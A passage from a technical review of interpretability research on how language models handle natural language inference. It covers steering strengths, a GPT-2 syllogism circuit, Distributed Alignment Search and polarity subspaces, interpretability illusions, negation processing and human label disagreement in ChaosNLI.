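Both sentences in each item are about the same company in the same month. A direction computed from the existing data may combine negation and "contradiction", and these items would indicate which influences the answer more. Until someone runs such a test, the steering results show that the directions influence the label, but not that they make the model treat a hypothesis as negated, generalised or otherwise edited.

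### Gemma and the size of the push

Aljaafari and colleagues interpret Gemma's failure to respond to steering as evidence that a model can keep operations well separated even if no single direction can control them. They cite Gemma's selectivity of 2.07, the highest of the four models. But that figure comes from the feed-forward output, and they steered the residual stream, where Gemma's selectivity was 1.35. Qwen3-1.7B, which did respond, had almost the same selectivity there, 1.34.

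Another possible explanation is that the added vector was too short. The researchers used the same three strengths, 5, 10 and 20, for every model. A principal direction has length 1, so the strength equals the length of the added vector. But the size of an edit's natural effect on the residual stream differs enormously between the models, as another table in the paper shows.

The paper does not compare the two quantities, but its figures allow a rough comparison. It gives the average size of an operation's differences within its own subspace, at the layer with the highest selectivity. The reported sizes are probably squared lengths, because their ratio matches the selectivity ratio, which is defined with squared lengths. The table compares the strongest push with the effect of an edit, both for squared lengths and for plain lengths.

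| Model | Reported size of an edit's effect | Push of 20 relative to edit, if the size is a length | Push of 20 relative to edit, if the size is a squared length | Forward success: principal | Forward success: mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.3 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 46% | 57% |
| Phi-3-mini | 24.4 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 32% | 53% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 166.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 8% | 24% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1,879.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 | near 0% | near 0% |

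Forward steering worked less often when the push was weaker relative to the edit. Gemma received by far the weakest push, at most half the size of an edit's effect. In the paper's tests with strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2, the effects of steering also fell substantially.

This makes scale a plausible but unproven explanation for Gemma's result. There are only four models, and inverse steering with the principal direction doesn't follow the same order, since it worked best in Qwen3-1.7B. The reported sizes come from one late layer per model, but the researchers steered at every layer, and a strength of 20 may have been a stronger push in earlier layers. The comparison is also less certain for the mean shift, because it depends on whether they first scaled it to length 1. If they didn't, a strength of 5 would push five times as far as the average edit, and Gemma's problem could be that the steering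 was too strong.

Other steering research indicates that scale matters. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) found that changing the tense or aspect of generated text required steering strengths of 5 to 25 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but 100 to 250 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper suggests that Qwen needs more because its internal states are larger.

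*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used strengths of 8 to 14 for a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 for a Gemma model. It attributes the gap mainly to the two sets of directions being scaled differently. But its formula divides each direction by its own length, so the strength should equal the length of the added vector in both models. If the researchers followed that formula, the vectors they added to Gemma were much longer than those they added to Llama.

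One remedy is to express the strength as a fraction of the state's own length, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \, \hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, so $\alpha = 0.1$ means a push one tenth as long as the state, in any layer of any model. Scaling to each state separately may be particularly useful for Gemma. According to *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), Gemma's states vary much more in length between inputs than Llama's or Qwen's do in most layers.

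A fixed strength can also create a misleading pattern across models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) added directions for concepts such as Paris to models of different sizes. Larger Qwen3 models seemed easier to steer when the directions were unscaled and the layer and strength were fixed. The trend was no longer detectable when they scaled the added vector to the length of the state and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts. Gemma-2-27B responded clearly to steering under these conditions. This makes it unlikely that Gemma models in general resist single directions, although Gemma-2-27B is larger and older than Gemma-3-4B and the task was not NLI.

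Repeating the NLI experiment on Gemma with scaled strengths would be straightforward, but strength can't be raised indefinitely. Wu and colleagues found that the intended effect peaked at low to intermediate strengths, then declined as the intervention degraded the model's output.

### A circuit for syllogisms

A direction that changes the answer doesn't show which parts of the model normally produce that answer. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025) looked for those parts in GPT-2 medium, a small language model from 2019. They wanted to find a *circuit*, a subset of the model's components that is both necessary and sufficient for its performance on a task.

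The task is to complete a syllogism such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The correct next token is C, and the tempting mistake is to repeat B, the *middle term* that links the two premises. The letters vary from item to item. The score is the difference between the model's raw scores, or logits, for the two tokens:

$$\delta = \mathrm{logit}(C) - \mathrm{logit}(B)$$

A positive score means that the model prefers the valid conclusion. To locate the components that produce this preference, Kim and colleagues used *activation patching*, which replaces states much as interchange interventions do:

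1. Run the model on the original syllogism, save its internal states and record $\delta$.
2. Run it on a corrupted version, such as "All A are B. All D are C. Therefore, all A are", in which C no longer follows.
3. Run the corrupted version again, but overwrite one component's output with the saved one.
4. Measure how much of the original preference for C returns.

Many of the important components were *attention heads*, the units within an attention component that copy information from some tokens to others. Kim and colleagues describe the process in four stages. Early heads repeat the first premise, which favours B as the continuation of "all A are". Other heads detect that B occurs twice. A head in layer 11 then reads from the second B and lowers B's score. Later heads carry information about the terms to the end of the prompt, where C ends up scoring higher than B.

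To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of selected heads with its average over many inputs. Performance fell when they did this to the circuit's heads, but was fully preserved when they did it to all the other heads instead. The circuit also worked when they replaced the letters with numbers or changed "all" to "each".

These tests are good evidence that the circuit produces the answer, but weaker evidence that it follows the logic of the syllogism. Changing the second B to D breaks the link between the premises but also removes the repetition of B. A model that merely suppressed whichever term appeared in both premises would respond to this edit in the same way.

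The prompt "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" could separate the two. B is again repeated, but here it is the right answer, because it completes the first premise and nothing implies that all A are C. A model that suppresses repeated terms would tend to answer C. Kim and colleagues do not claim that the model applies general rules of logic, and describe the mechanism as a form of error correction.

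The results on other kinds of syllogism support their caution. GPT-2 medium reached at least 60% accuracy on four of the 15 valid forms they tested. None of the four contains negation, and the circuit was necessary and sufficient for all of them. The model scored below 50% on most of the forms with negation, and only 4% on one of them.

World knowledge also affects the process. Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with words to form premises that were either true ("All men are humans. All humans are mortal") or false ("All pilots are people. All people are blond"). The circuit was necessary in both cases, but on its own it recovered much of the model's performance only when the premises were true.

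In a second test, Kim and colleagues changed only the subject of the syllogism, which shouldn't affect the choice between C and B. The average change in $\delta$ was close to zero with letters, but with words $\delta$ fell by 0.66 on average, though the effect varied widely between items. They conclude that additional heads bring in knowledge about the particular words and interfere with the circuit.

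They found similar suppression in larger versions of GPT-2, two Pythia models and Llama-3.2-1B. Two small Qwen2.5 models also suppressed the middle term, but at the last token of the prompt. Whether the premises were true or false affected the models less consistently. Llama-3.2-1B scored 81% with true premises and 70% with false ones, whereas Pythia-410M did better with false premises, at 51% compared with 40%.

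## Learned subspaces and the processing of negation

Kim and colleagues located their syllogism circuit by overwriting the whole output of a component, including any unrelated information it held. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), a method that learns which part of a state to replace.

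### Replacing part of a state

Their running example is a tiny network that computes "and". Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for true and 0 for false. The network turns this pair of numbers by 20 degrees, which gives two hidden numbers:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

It answers "true" if their sum is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are true.

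Suppose we run the network on (false, true) and want to change the first input to true inside the network, leaving the second alone. The answer should become "true". We can take the new value from any other run whose first input is true, but the result depends on what we swap:

| Input of the other run | Expected answer | Swap both hidden numbers | Swap only $h_1$ | Swap along the direction (0.94, 0.34) |
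|---|---|---|---|---|
| (true, true) | true | true | false | true |
| (true, false) | true | false | true | true |

Swapping both $h_1$ and $h_2$ also replaces the second input, so it fails if the other run has a different second input. Swapping $h_1$ alone moves a mixture of the two inputs. The combination $0.94\,h_1 + 0.34\,h_2$ equals $x_1$, so a swap along that direction changes only the first input.

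In a real model nobody knows the right directions in advance, so DAS searches for them:

1. Write down an algorithm for the task. Choose one of its variables, a layer, a token, and a number of directions $k$.
2. Pair up inputs. The model will process the *base* input, and the *source* input supplies a new value for the variable. The algorithm gives the answer to expect after the swap.
3. Start with arbitrary directions, swap the states along them, and let the remaining layers run.
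4. Adjust the directions by gradient descent so that the model's answers match the expected ones more often. Leave the model's own weights unchanged.
5. Measure the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of the learned directions, preferably on new pairs.

If the columns of the matrix $B$ are the $k$ directions, which are perpendicular and have length 1, the swap is

$$\tilde{h} = h_{\text{base}} + B B^{\top}\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

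Multiplying by $BB^{\top}$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace. The new state therefore matches the source inside the subspace and the base everywhere else. If $k$ equals the vector's number of dimensions, the formula becomes an ordinary whole-vector swap.

The search in step 4 also creates the method's main risk. It rewards any directions that produce the expected answers, whatever those directions represent.

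### A perfect score on MoNLI

In 2020, swapping whole vectors in a fine-tuned BERT matched the INFER algorithm consistently only within small subsets of MoNLI. For the DAS study, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT until it labelled every MoNLI item correctly. They then searched the start marker's 768-number vector for two variables, the relation between the nouns and the presence of "not". The table gives IIA with 256 directions per variable.

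| Variable swapped | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun relation and negation | 67% | 100% | 86% |
| Noun relation only | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Identity of one noun | 88% | 96% | 88% |

Replacing each learned direction with the closest single number in the vector reduced interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to about 50%, no better than guessing. The information is spread over many numbers in the vector.

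The 100% figure is the best of three runs, measured on the same pairs that were used to train the directions. The two subspaces together also take up 512 of the 768 dimensions, but IIA at layer 9 was still 96% with only 64 directions per variable.

A subspace that passes this test might encode the relation between the nouns, or it might encode the nouns themselves, which later layers then compare. To find out which, Geiger and colleagues froze the relation's subspace and ran DAS again inside it, this time looking for the identity of one noun. Swapping the relation should have a different effect from swapping one noun. For example, the base might have "poodle" in the premise and "animal" in the hypothesis, while the source has "animal" in the premise and "dog" in the hypothesis. Copying the source's relation should make BERT treat the hypothesis noun as more specific than the premise noun.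 Copying only "dog" gives the pair "poodle" and "dog", in which the hypothesis noun is still more general.

Noun swaps inside the relation's subspace at layer 9 gave the predicted answer 97% to 98% of the time. Geiger and colleagues conclude that what looked like a representation of entailment was a "data structure" containing two words. The same check gave a different result for a small network that tests whether two pairs of objects are either both equal or both unequal. Inside the subspace for "the first pair is equal", a search for the identity of the first object reached only about 50% accuracy, so that network apparently did store equality itself.

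The noun swaps show that the MoNLI subspace holds more than the relation, but they are weaker evidence that it holds word identities. A noun swap, like a whole-vector swap, could succeed by transferring only how specific a noun is.

### Matching events and comparing polarities

*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* uses DAS to test a different algorithm on two decoder-only models without fine-tuning them. Each item has one or three premises, called assumptions, and a hypothesis, called the claim. The model chooses among T (the claim must be true), F (it must be false) and U (unknown), which correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral.

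Every sentence describes an event $z$, made up of a subject, a verb and an object. It also has a polarity $p$, which is $+1$ if the sentence affirms the event and $-1$ if it denies it. For assumption $i$ and claim $c$, the algorithm computes

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_i = z_c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \rho_i = p_i\,p_c \qquad r = \sum_i m_i\,\rho_i$$

The variable $m_i$ records whether the events match. The *relative polarity* $\rho_i$ is $+1$ if the two polarities agree and $-1$ if they differ. The answer is T if $r = 1$, F if $r = -1$, and U if $r = 0$.

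If the assumption is "John did not visit PlaceA" and the claim is "John visited PlaceA", the events match, so $m = 1$. The polarities are $-1$ and $+1$, so $\rho = -1$ and $r = -1$, and the answer is F. If the claim is instead "John visited PlaceB", $\rho$ is still $-1$, but the events differ, so $m = 0$ and $r = 0$, and the answer is U. Relative polarity therefore affects the answer only when the events match.

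With several assumptions, only the matching one should count. Here the claim is "John did not visit PlaceA":

| Assumption | $m_i$ | $\rho_i$ | $m_i\rho_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma reached PlaceC. | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| John did not visit PlaceA. | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Lucy did not enter PlaceB. | 0 | +1 | 0 |

The sum is $+1$, so the answer is T. The algorithm assumes that at most one assumption matches, and that two events match only if all three parts are identical. So when "No one visited PlaceA" is followed by "John visited PlaceA", it gives U because the subjects differ, but the correct answer is F.

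### Which models solve the task

The researchers gave seven open-weight models 42,000 prompts built from people's names, 10 verbs and six invented places and objects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | One assumption, matching event | One assumption, different event | Three assumptions, one matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7 | 94.8 | 98.1 |
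| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3 | 98.9 | 89.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1 | 57.4 | 91.6 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9 | 51.7 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1 | 0.1 | 50.0 |

Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 answered T to almost everything. Limited computing power restricted the internal analysis to Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, so its results cover two of the three models that could do the task.

The models' raw scores also followed the algorithm's predictions. With a matching event, both models scored T or F above U, by an average of 3.35 points in Qwen3-8B and 1.90 in Phi-4 Mini. When any part of the event differed, they scored U higher. In prompts with three assumptions, adding or removing a negation in the matching one changed the difference between the scores for T and F by 14.29 points in Qwen3-8B and 10.19 in Phi-4 Mini. Doing the same to an irrelevant assumption changed it by only 0.39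 and 0.66 points, respectively.

These results show that the two models respond to polarity only when the content matches, but the models could be detecting a match by counting shared words, much like the models that failed HANS, rather than by recognising the same event. Counting words would produce the same behaviour because matching assumptions contain all the claim's content words and the others lack at least one. Pairs such as "John visited Emma" and "Emma visited John" would separate the two explanations, but the dataset contains none because its objects are never people.

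### Controls for what a subspace holds

The researchers then used DAS to look for four variables inside the models: the assumption's polarity, the claim's polarity, relative polarity and matching. They learned 64 directions for each variable at every second layer, both at the last token of the claim and at the token after "Answer:". Test events never appeared in training.

A swap could change the answer as predicted while transferring a different variable from the one intended, so they built control pairs in which the candidate variables predict different answers. To test for the claim's polarity, they used a source whose two polarities are the reverse of the base's. In the John example, the base has a negative assumption and a positive claim about the visit, and the source has a positive assumption and a negative claim. Both have the answer F. Copying only the claim's polarity into the base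 makes both of its polarities negative, so the answer should change to T. If the subspace held relative polarity or the answer itself, the answer would stay F.

The controls for matching work similarly. Suppose the claim is "John visited PlaceA", the base assumption is "John did not visit PlaceB" (answer U), and the source assumption is "John visited PlaceA" (answer T). Copying only the fact that the events match should let the base's own opposite polarities determine the answer, giving F, whereas copying the source's answer would give T.

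Each subspace's score, which the study calls *confirmatory IIA*, is its lowest result on any control. If a subspace got 95%, 93% and 40% on three controls, the average would be 76%, but the confirmatory score would be 40%. The table gives this score for the layers the study selected.

| Variable | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
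| Assumption's polarity | 68.3% | 41.7% | 70.2% | 15.3% |
| Claim's polarity | 77.0% | 52.4% | 88.1% | 13.3% |
| Relative polarity | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Matching | 88.4% | 68.9% | 90.7% | 62.9% |

The separate polarities are easiest to find at the end of the claim and largely fade by the answer, while relative polarity remains, as expected if the models compare the polarities and then keep only the result. The assumption's polarity could also be found at the end of the assumption, four layers earlier than at the end of the claim.

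The near-perfect score for relative polarity is harder to interpret than the lower scores. If the events match, the claim is true exactly when the polarities agree, so a subspace for relative polarity and a subspace for "true or false" would pass the same controls. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* acknowledges that its experiments can't tell them apart. Aljaafari and colleagues' steering results, where each operation had a single target label, have a similar ambiguity.

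The prompt explains the letters T, F and U after the claim, and a decoder-only model can't use later tokens, so the subspace can't contain a choice of letter at the end of the claim. This rules out one version of the problem, but the subspace can still contain a judgement that the claim is true or false.

Antonyms could separate that judgement from relative polarity. "The door is open" and "The door is closed" are both affirmative, but they can't both be true of the same door at the same time. Suppose we swap the subspace from this item into one where the assumption and claim are the same affirmative sentence. The answer should stay T if the subspace holds relative polarity, because the polarities agree in both items, and become F if it holds the judgement.

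Although the researchers learned the subspace only from sentences with "did not", swaps from those sentences into sentences with "never", "failed to" or "it is not the case that" also succeeded at least 98.3% of the time. "Failed to" contains no negation word, so the subspace doesn't just encode the presence of "not". But it could instead encode a true-or-false judgement, which would transfer equally well because it doesn't depend on how a sentence expresses negation.

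### Opening the gate

Finding two variables separately doesn't show that the model combines them. To test whether it does, the researchers took base items whose events do not match and made two swaps at the end of the claim. One source supplied the information that the events match, and another supplied the relative polarity. The second source also had non-matching events, so its answer was U and the swap could not copy a T or F from it.

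The double swap produced the expected answer 92.3% of the time for F and 98.5% for T in Qwen3-8B, and 62.8% and 92.3% in Phi-4 Mini. Neither swap alone exceeded 12.5%. The study presents this as evidence that the two subspaces interact, but not that the model literally multiplies $m$ by $\rho$.

A further test casts doubt on what the relative-polarity swap contributed. This time the researchers used base items with matching events and swapped only the relative-polarity subspace. The table shows how often the answer matched the algorithm's prediction.

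| Source events | Source's relative polarity | Expected effect | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | same as base | no change | 85.5% | 85.5% | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| match | opposite | reversal | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| differ | same as base | no change | 13.5% | 1.6% | 11.0% | 0.1% |
| differ | opposite | reversal | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

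When the source's events differed, the swap almost always reversed the base's answer, regardless of the source's relative polarity. The high scores in the last row are therefore not evidence that the subspace carried the right value. The study concludes that the model may represent relative polarity only when events match, or may represent it differently when they don't. The answer for non-matching events is U regardless of relative polarity, so the model can answer correctly without computing it.

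The training data suggest another explanation. A fifth of the training pairs for this subspace combined a matching base with a non-matching source, and the source always had the opposite relative polarity. The expected effect in these pairs was always a reversal, so the search could succeed by finding directions along which any non-matching source reverses the answer. The study notes that training never included the case that failed, and that a better subspace may therefore exist. Adding non-matching sources with the same relative polarity to the training pairs would be a simple way to test this.

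This also weakens the result of the double swap. In the earlier tests, opening the gate alone gave the answer that fits the base's own relative polarity at least 88% of the time. Here, opening the gate alone gave the expected answer at most 12.5% of the time, so the expected answer must nearly always have been the opposite of the one that fits the base's relative polarity. A second swap that simply reversed the base's answer would have scored as well as one that carried over the source's relative polarity. Double swaps in which the base and the source have the same relative polarity would distinguish these possibilities.

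### Transfer to MultiNLI

To test whether the subspaces work on ordinary sentences, the researchers used MultiNLI items from Hossain and colleagues' negation study. Each item and its three negated versions form a square. They used the 155 squares in which the label is entailment when the polarities agree and contradiction when they differ, and 101 squares in which the label is always neutral.

The selection makes the test easier to pass. In the 155 squares, the premise entails the hypothesis and the premise's negation entails the hypothesis's negation, so the two sentences must mean nearly the same thing. Many inferences involve sentences that differ more in meaning. In Hossain and colleagues' example about people working on computers, negating only the premise makes the label neutral, but relative polarity would predict F.

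The researchers kept the subspaces they had learned from the artificial sentences. In the table, a swap of relative polarity counts as successful if the preference between T and F goes in the predicted direction, even if the model ranks U above both.

| Measure | Phi-4 Mini | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without any swap | 54.8% | 80.2% |
| Squares with all four answers correct | 18.1% | 54.8% |
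| Same relative polarity keeps the preference (answer token) | 84.2% | 94.6% |
| Opposite relative polarity reverses it (answer token) | 84.6% | 91.4% |
| Opposite relative polarity reverses it (end of claim) | 62.0% | 41.4% |
| Closing the gate gives U (answer token) | 88.9% | 77.9% |
| Opening the gate gives T or F as predicted (answer token) | 65.7% | 63.9% |

The transfer is impressive at the answer token, especially for Phi-4 Mini, which solved fewer than one in five squares. The two subspaces also have different functions. Swapping the relative polarity subspace instead of the matching subspace moved answers between U and either T or F only 5% to 14% of the time.

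However, reversing the preference at the end of the claim worked much less well, and in Qwen3-8B it failed more often than it succeeded. A subspace is most likely to hold a finished decision at the answer token. A direction for "true or false" would explain why swaps there worked on items the model couldn't reliably solve, since the swaps would supply a decision the model had failed to reach. The MultiNLI results are therefore better evidence for a general decision direction than for a general comparison of polarities.

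### Swaps that create unnatural states

All of these results assume that a successful swap works through a mechanism the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues challenged this assumption for DAS in 2023. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument that a subspace can combine directions the model ignores with *dormant* directions, which affect the output but don't vary between ordinary inputs.

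This can be misleading. Suppose a state contains a number $a$ that is 4 for affirmative claims and −4 for negated ones, but later layers never use it. Another number, $b$, is 0 for every ordinary input, though any other value would change the answer. DAS may select the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$. If the base has $(a, b) = (4, 0)$ and the source has $(-4, 0)$, they differ by $(-8, 0)$. The part of this difference along the diagonal is $(-4, -4)$, so the swap produces $(0, -4)$. The answer changes because $b$ changed, and we would wrongly conclude that the model uses $a$.

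In 2024, all five developers of DAS co-wrote a reply disputing these "interpretability illusion" arguments. The arithmetic shows that such a subspace is possible, but how often DAS finds one in a trained model has to be measured empirically.

The polarity study includes a test of necessity, but it wouldn't detect the problem. The test replaces a state's coordinates in the learned subspace with those from a randomly chosen input, then does the same with a random subspace of equal size. Accuracy fell by 35 to 64 points more with the learned subspaces than with the random ones. In the invented example, random replacement along the diagonal would also change $b$ and lower accuracy, even though the model ignores $a$.

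Grant and colleagues show that swaps can easily create states that the model never produces on its own. For example, if all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the circle. They also measured this effect for three common kinds of intervention, including a version of DAS applied to a 7-billion-parameter language model. In each case, the altered states were further from the natural ones than natural states were from each other.

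Such a departure is harmless if it does not affect later layers, but misleading if it activates something that normally stays inactive. In one of Grant and colleagues' small networks, adding the average difference between two classes changes the classification as intended, but for one input the change comes entirely from a unit that no natural input of either class activates. A swap can also appear harmless in the contexts a researcher tests but change the behaviour in others.

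Grant and colleagues propose adding a term to the DAS training objective that pulls each altered state towards the average of natural states with the same variable values. In the 7-billion-parameter model, giving this term a small weight made the altered states more natural without reducing IIA. In artificial tasks, subspaces trained this way also transferred better to new data. As they acknowledge, the added term makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't exclude them. It would be easy to try in the polarity study, where natural examples exist for every combination of matching and relative polarity.

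### How flexible the search may be

A more powerful search can fit an algorithm that the model doesn't use. DAS looks for straight directions by rotating the state before swapping some of its coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allow any reversible transformation instead. Under a few assumptions, chiefly that the network solves the task and that no layer loses information about the input, they prove that some transformation aligns *any* algorithm with *any* network. With such transformations allowed, even a perfect IIA would give no information about how the network works.

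The proof shows that such a transformation exists, but not that training can find it or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible transformations on small Pythia language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Flexible transformations reached nearly perfect IIA on held-out examples even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. With straight directions, IIA came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

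An IIA score is thus meaningful largely because the search is restricted to straight directions, but this restriction isn't a complete safeguard. Geiger and colleagues ran ordinary DAS on random networks that solved their object-comparison task no better than chance. The search didn't raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large random network offers more structure to exploit. They conclude that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure, but their results support this better for small networks than for very large ones.

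The polarity study is less vulnerable to this problem than the MoNLI study because it used far fewer directions, tested them on new events, and required success on every control. Running the polarity search on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights would show how much of the IIA the search can produce without a trained model.

### Negation when the model has to find the answer

In NLI, the model only judges a claim it is given. *How Language Models Process Negation* examines prompts where the model has to complete a sentence, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The researchers wrote 162 questions in four formats, each with an affirmative and a negated version, and compared the scores of two candidate answers, such as "frog" and "mammal".

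Six open-weight models preferred the right answer in 92% to 97% of affirmative prompts, but in only 45% to 58% of negated ones. Adding the negation shifted their preference in the right direction 95% to 98% of the time, but the shift was often too small to change the answer.

Some models in the polarity study showed a similar but weaker pattern. Llama 3.1 8B nearly always answered T, but reversing the relevant polarity moved its scores in the right direction 75.5% of the time. Gemma 2 9B's scores moved in the right direction 40.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. Sensitivity to negation in one task therefore doesn't guarantee it in another.

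*How Language Models Process Negation* attributes many of the errors to attention in the middle and late layers, which promotes words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "amphibian". To test this, the researchers chose a layer and, from there onwards, let the last token attend only to itself and the first token. This raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%. They report results for the best starting layer in each model, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

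They also considered two ways a model might reach the right answer. It could *suppress* words related to the negated concept, or *construct* a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" directly promotes "solid". In Llama-3.1-8B, information about "not" reaches the negated word by about layer 4, and attention around layer 14 passes information about the phrase to the last token. Blocking that attention sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts.

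To see what this attention contributes, the researchers listed the ten words that each attention output from layers 10 to 18 promoted most, and had a language model judge whether any fitted the negated phrase. At least one did for more than 80% of the prompts. Among the words that the outputs suppressed most, the language model found one related to the negated concept for just over 30% of the prompts. The researchers conclude that models both construct the meaning of the negated phrase and suppress the concept being negated, but that they mainly do the former.

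The comparison is biased towards construction, because far more words fit "not in Asia" than are closely related to Asia, and each prompt had up to 90 chances to produce one. Counting the same words in the outputs for affirmative prompts would give a baseline. If "solid" is also promoted when the prompt calls for a gas, it may come from the topic rather than the negation.

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) give suppression a larger role. The recent open and closed models they tested repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, for example answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. They found attention heads and neurons that suppress retrieval of "Madrid" and promote a favoured alternative from the same category, such as "Paris".

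"Solid" may also be such a favoured alternative. A model could produce it by working out what "not gas" leaves, or by defaulting to a common state of matter once something suppresses "gas". Prompts that also exclude the favoured answer, such as a request for a state of matter that is neither a gas nor a solid, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

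## When people disagree about the label

Every experiment on a controlled pair compares a model's answer with one the researcher fixed in advance. If the fixed answer is wrong, a correct response counts as an error, and an intervention that works as intended counts as a failure. Interventions are especially vulnerable to wrong labels because their expected answers can depend on several items. If each label independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, a swap whose expected answer depends on two labels has a 19% chance of relying on at least one wrong label.

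Some labels are simply wrong, such as the one for "hired new staff" in the six-operation dataset, where that phrase still follows from the premise. Items that careful readers label differently are harder to deal with.

### Disagreement that persists

Dataset builders usually treat disagreement as noise around one true answer and remove it by majority vote. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested this assumption on 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI. Fifty crowd workers rated each pair by moving a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true" instead of choosing a label. Filtering out unreliable workers left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

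If people share one answer and differ only by random error, their ratings of a pair should form a single bell curve. If they split into camps, several curves should fit better. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both models to most of the ratings for each pair and tested them on ten ratings they had held back. One curve was enough for most pairs. For 20% of pairs, the model that allowed several curves gave a second curve more than a fifth of the weight, and extra curves generally improved the prediction of the held-back ratings. In one disputed pair, the label depends on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

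Pavlick and Kwiatkowski conclude that such disagreement is often a reproducible signal. Their test shows that a split recurs among similar workers, but not that both readings are legitimate, since a misreading shared by many workers would also recur. Because the rating slider has fixed ends, ratings of an easy pair may also pile up at one end and trail off towards the middle. Two bell curves fit that lopsided shape better than one, even when the workers don't form two distinct groups.

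Their second experiment used edits much like those in controlled pairs. They replaced one word in a Wikipedia sentence with another. The word pairs included 100 pairs of a general and a specific term, 100 pairs of antonyms, and 100 pairs of co-hyponyms (sibling terms). Workers rated the two words alone, the two sentences, or the edited sentence after a full paragraph.

| What the raters saw | Variance of ratings | Gain from allowing several curves |
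|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Two sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| A paragraph and a sentence | 0.56 | 0.22 |

Disagreement increased with context, although the last two increases do not differ significantly. In one example, raters who saw only the words mostly agreed that "boating" neither implies nor rules out "picnicking". When raters saw a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, most leaned towards contradiction and a smaller group towards neutral. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people give single words a default reading, while context gives them more to speculate about. They call the result exploratory, partly because longer texts take more effort, which could itself increase the variance. Still, the result does not support the idea that adding background to a controlled pair will settle its label.

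### A hundred labels per item

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset that includes 1,514 SNLI items and 1,599 MultiNLI items, each with 100 new votes among the three usual labels. They chose items whose gold label had won only three of the original five votes. Workers had to pass an entry test, and about a tenth of their later items were hidden checks with a known answer.

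The new majority label differed from the gold label for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MultiNLI items. These items make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because Nie and colleagues did not relabel items with four or five matching votes.

Many of these changes probably come from the small number of original votes. Suppose 60% of people would call an item neutral and 40% would call it an entailment. A majority of five random voters would choose entailment 32% of the time, while a majority of 100 would do so about 2% of the time. In SNLI, one of the five votes is also the label that the writer was asked to produce. In one item, the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The gold label was entailment, but 93 of the 100 new workers chose neutral.

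On other items, people stay divided no matter how many vote. One premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis says the person "is falling to safety with the parachute". Of the 100 workers, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral, so any gold label for this item is arbitrary.

Nie and colleagues then tested whether models' probabilities for the three labels match the human votes. They trained several encoders on SNLI and MultiNLI and measured the *Jensen-Shannon distance* between the human distribution $p$ and the model's distribution $q$:

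$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, m)}, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

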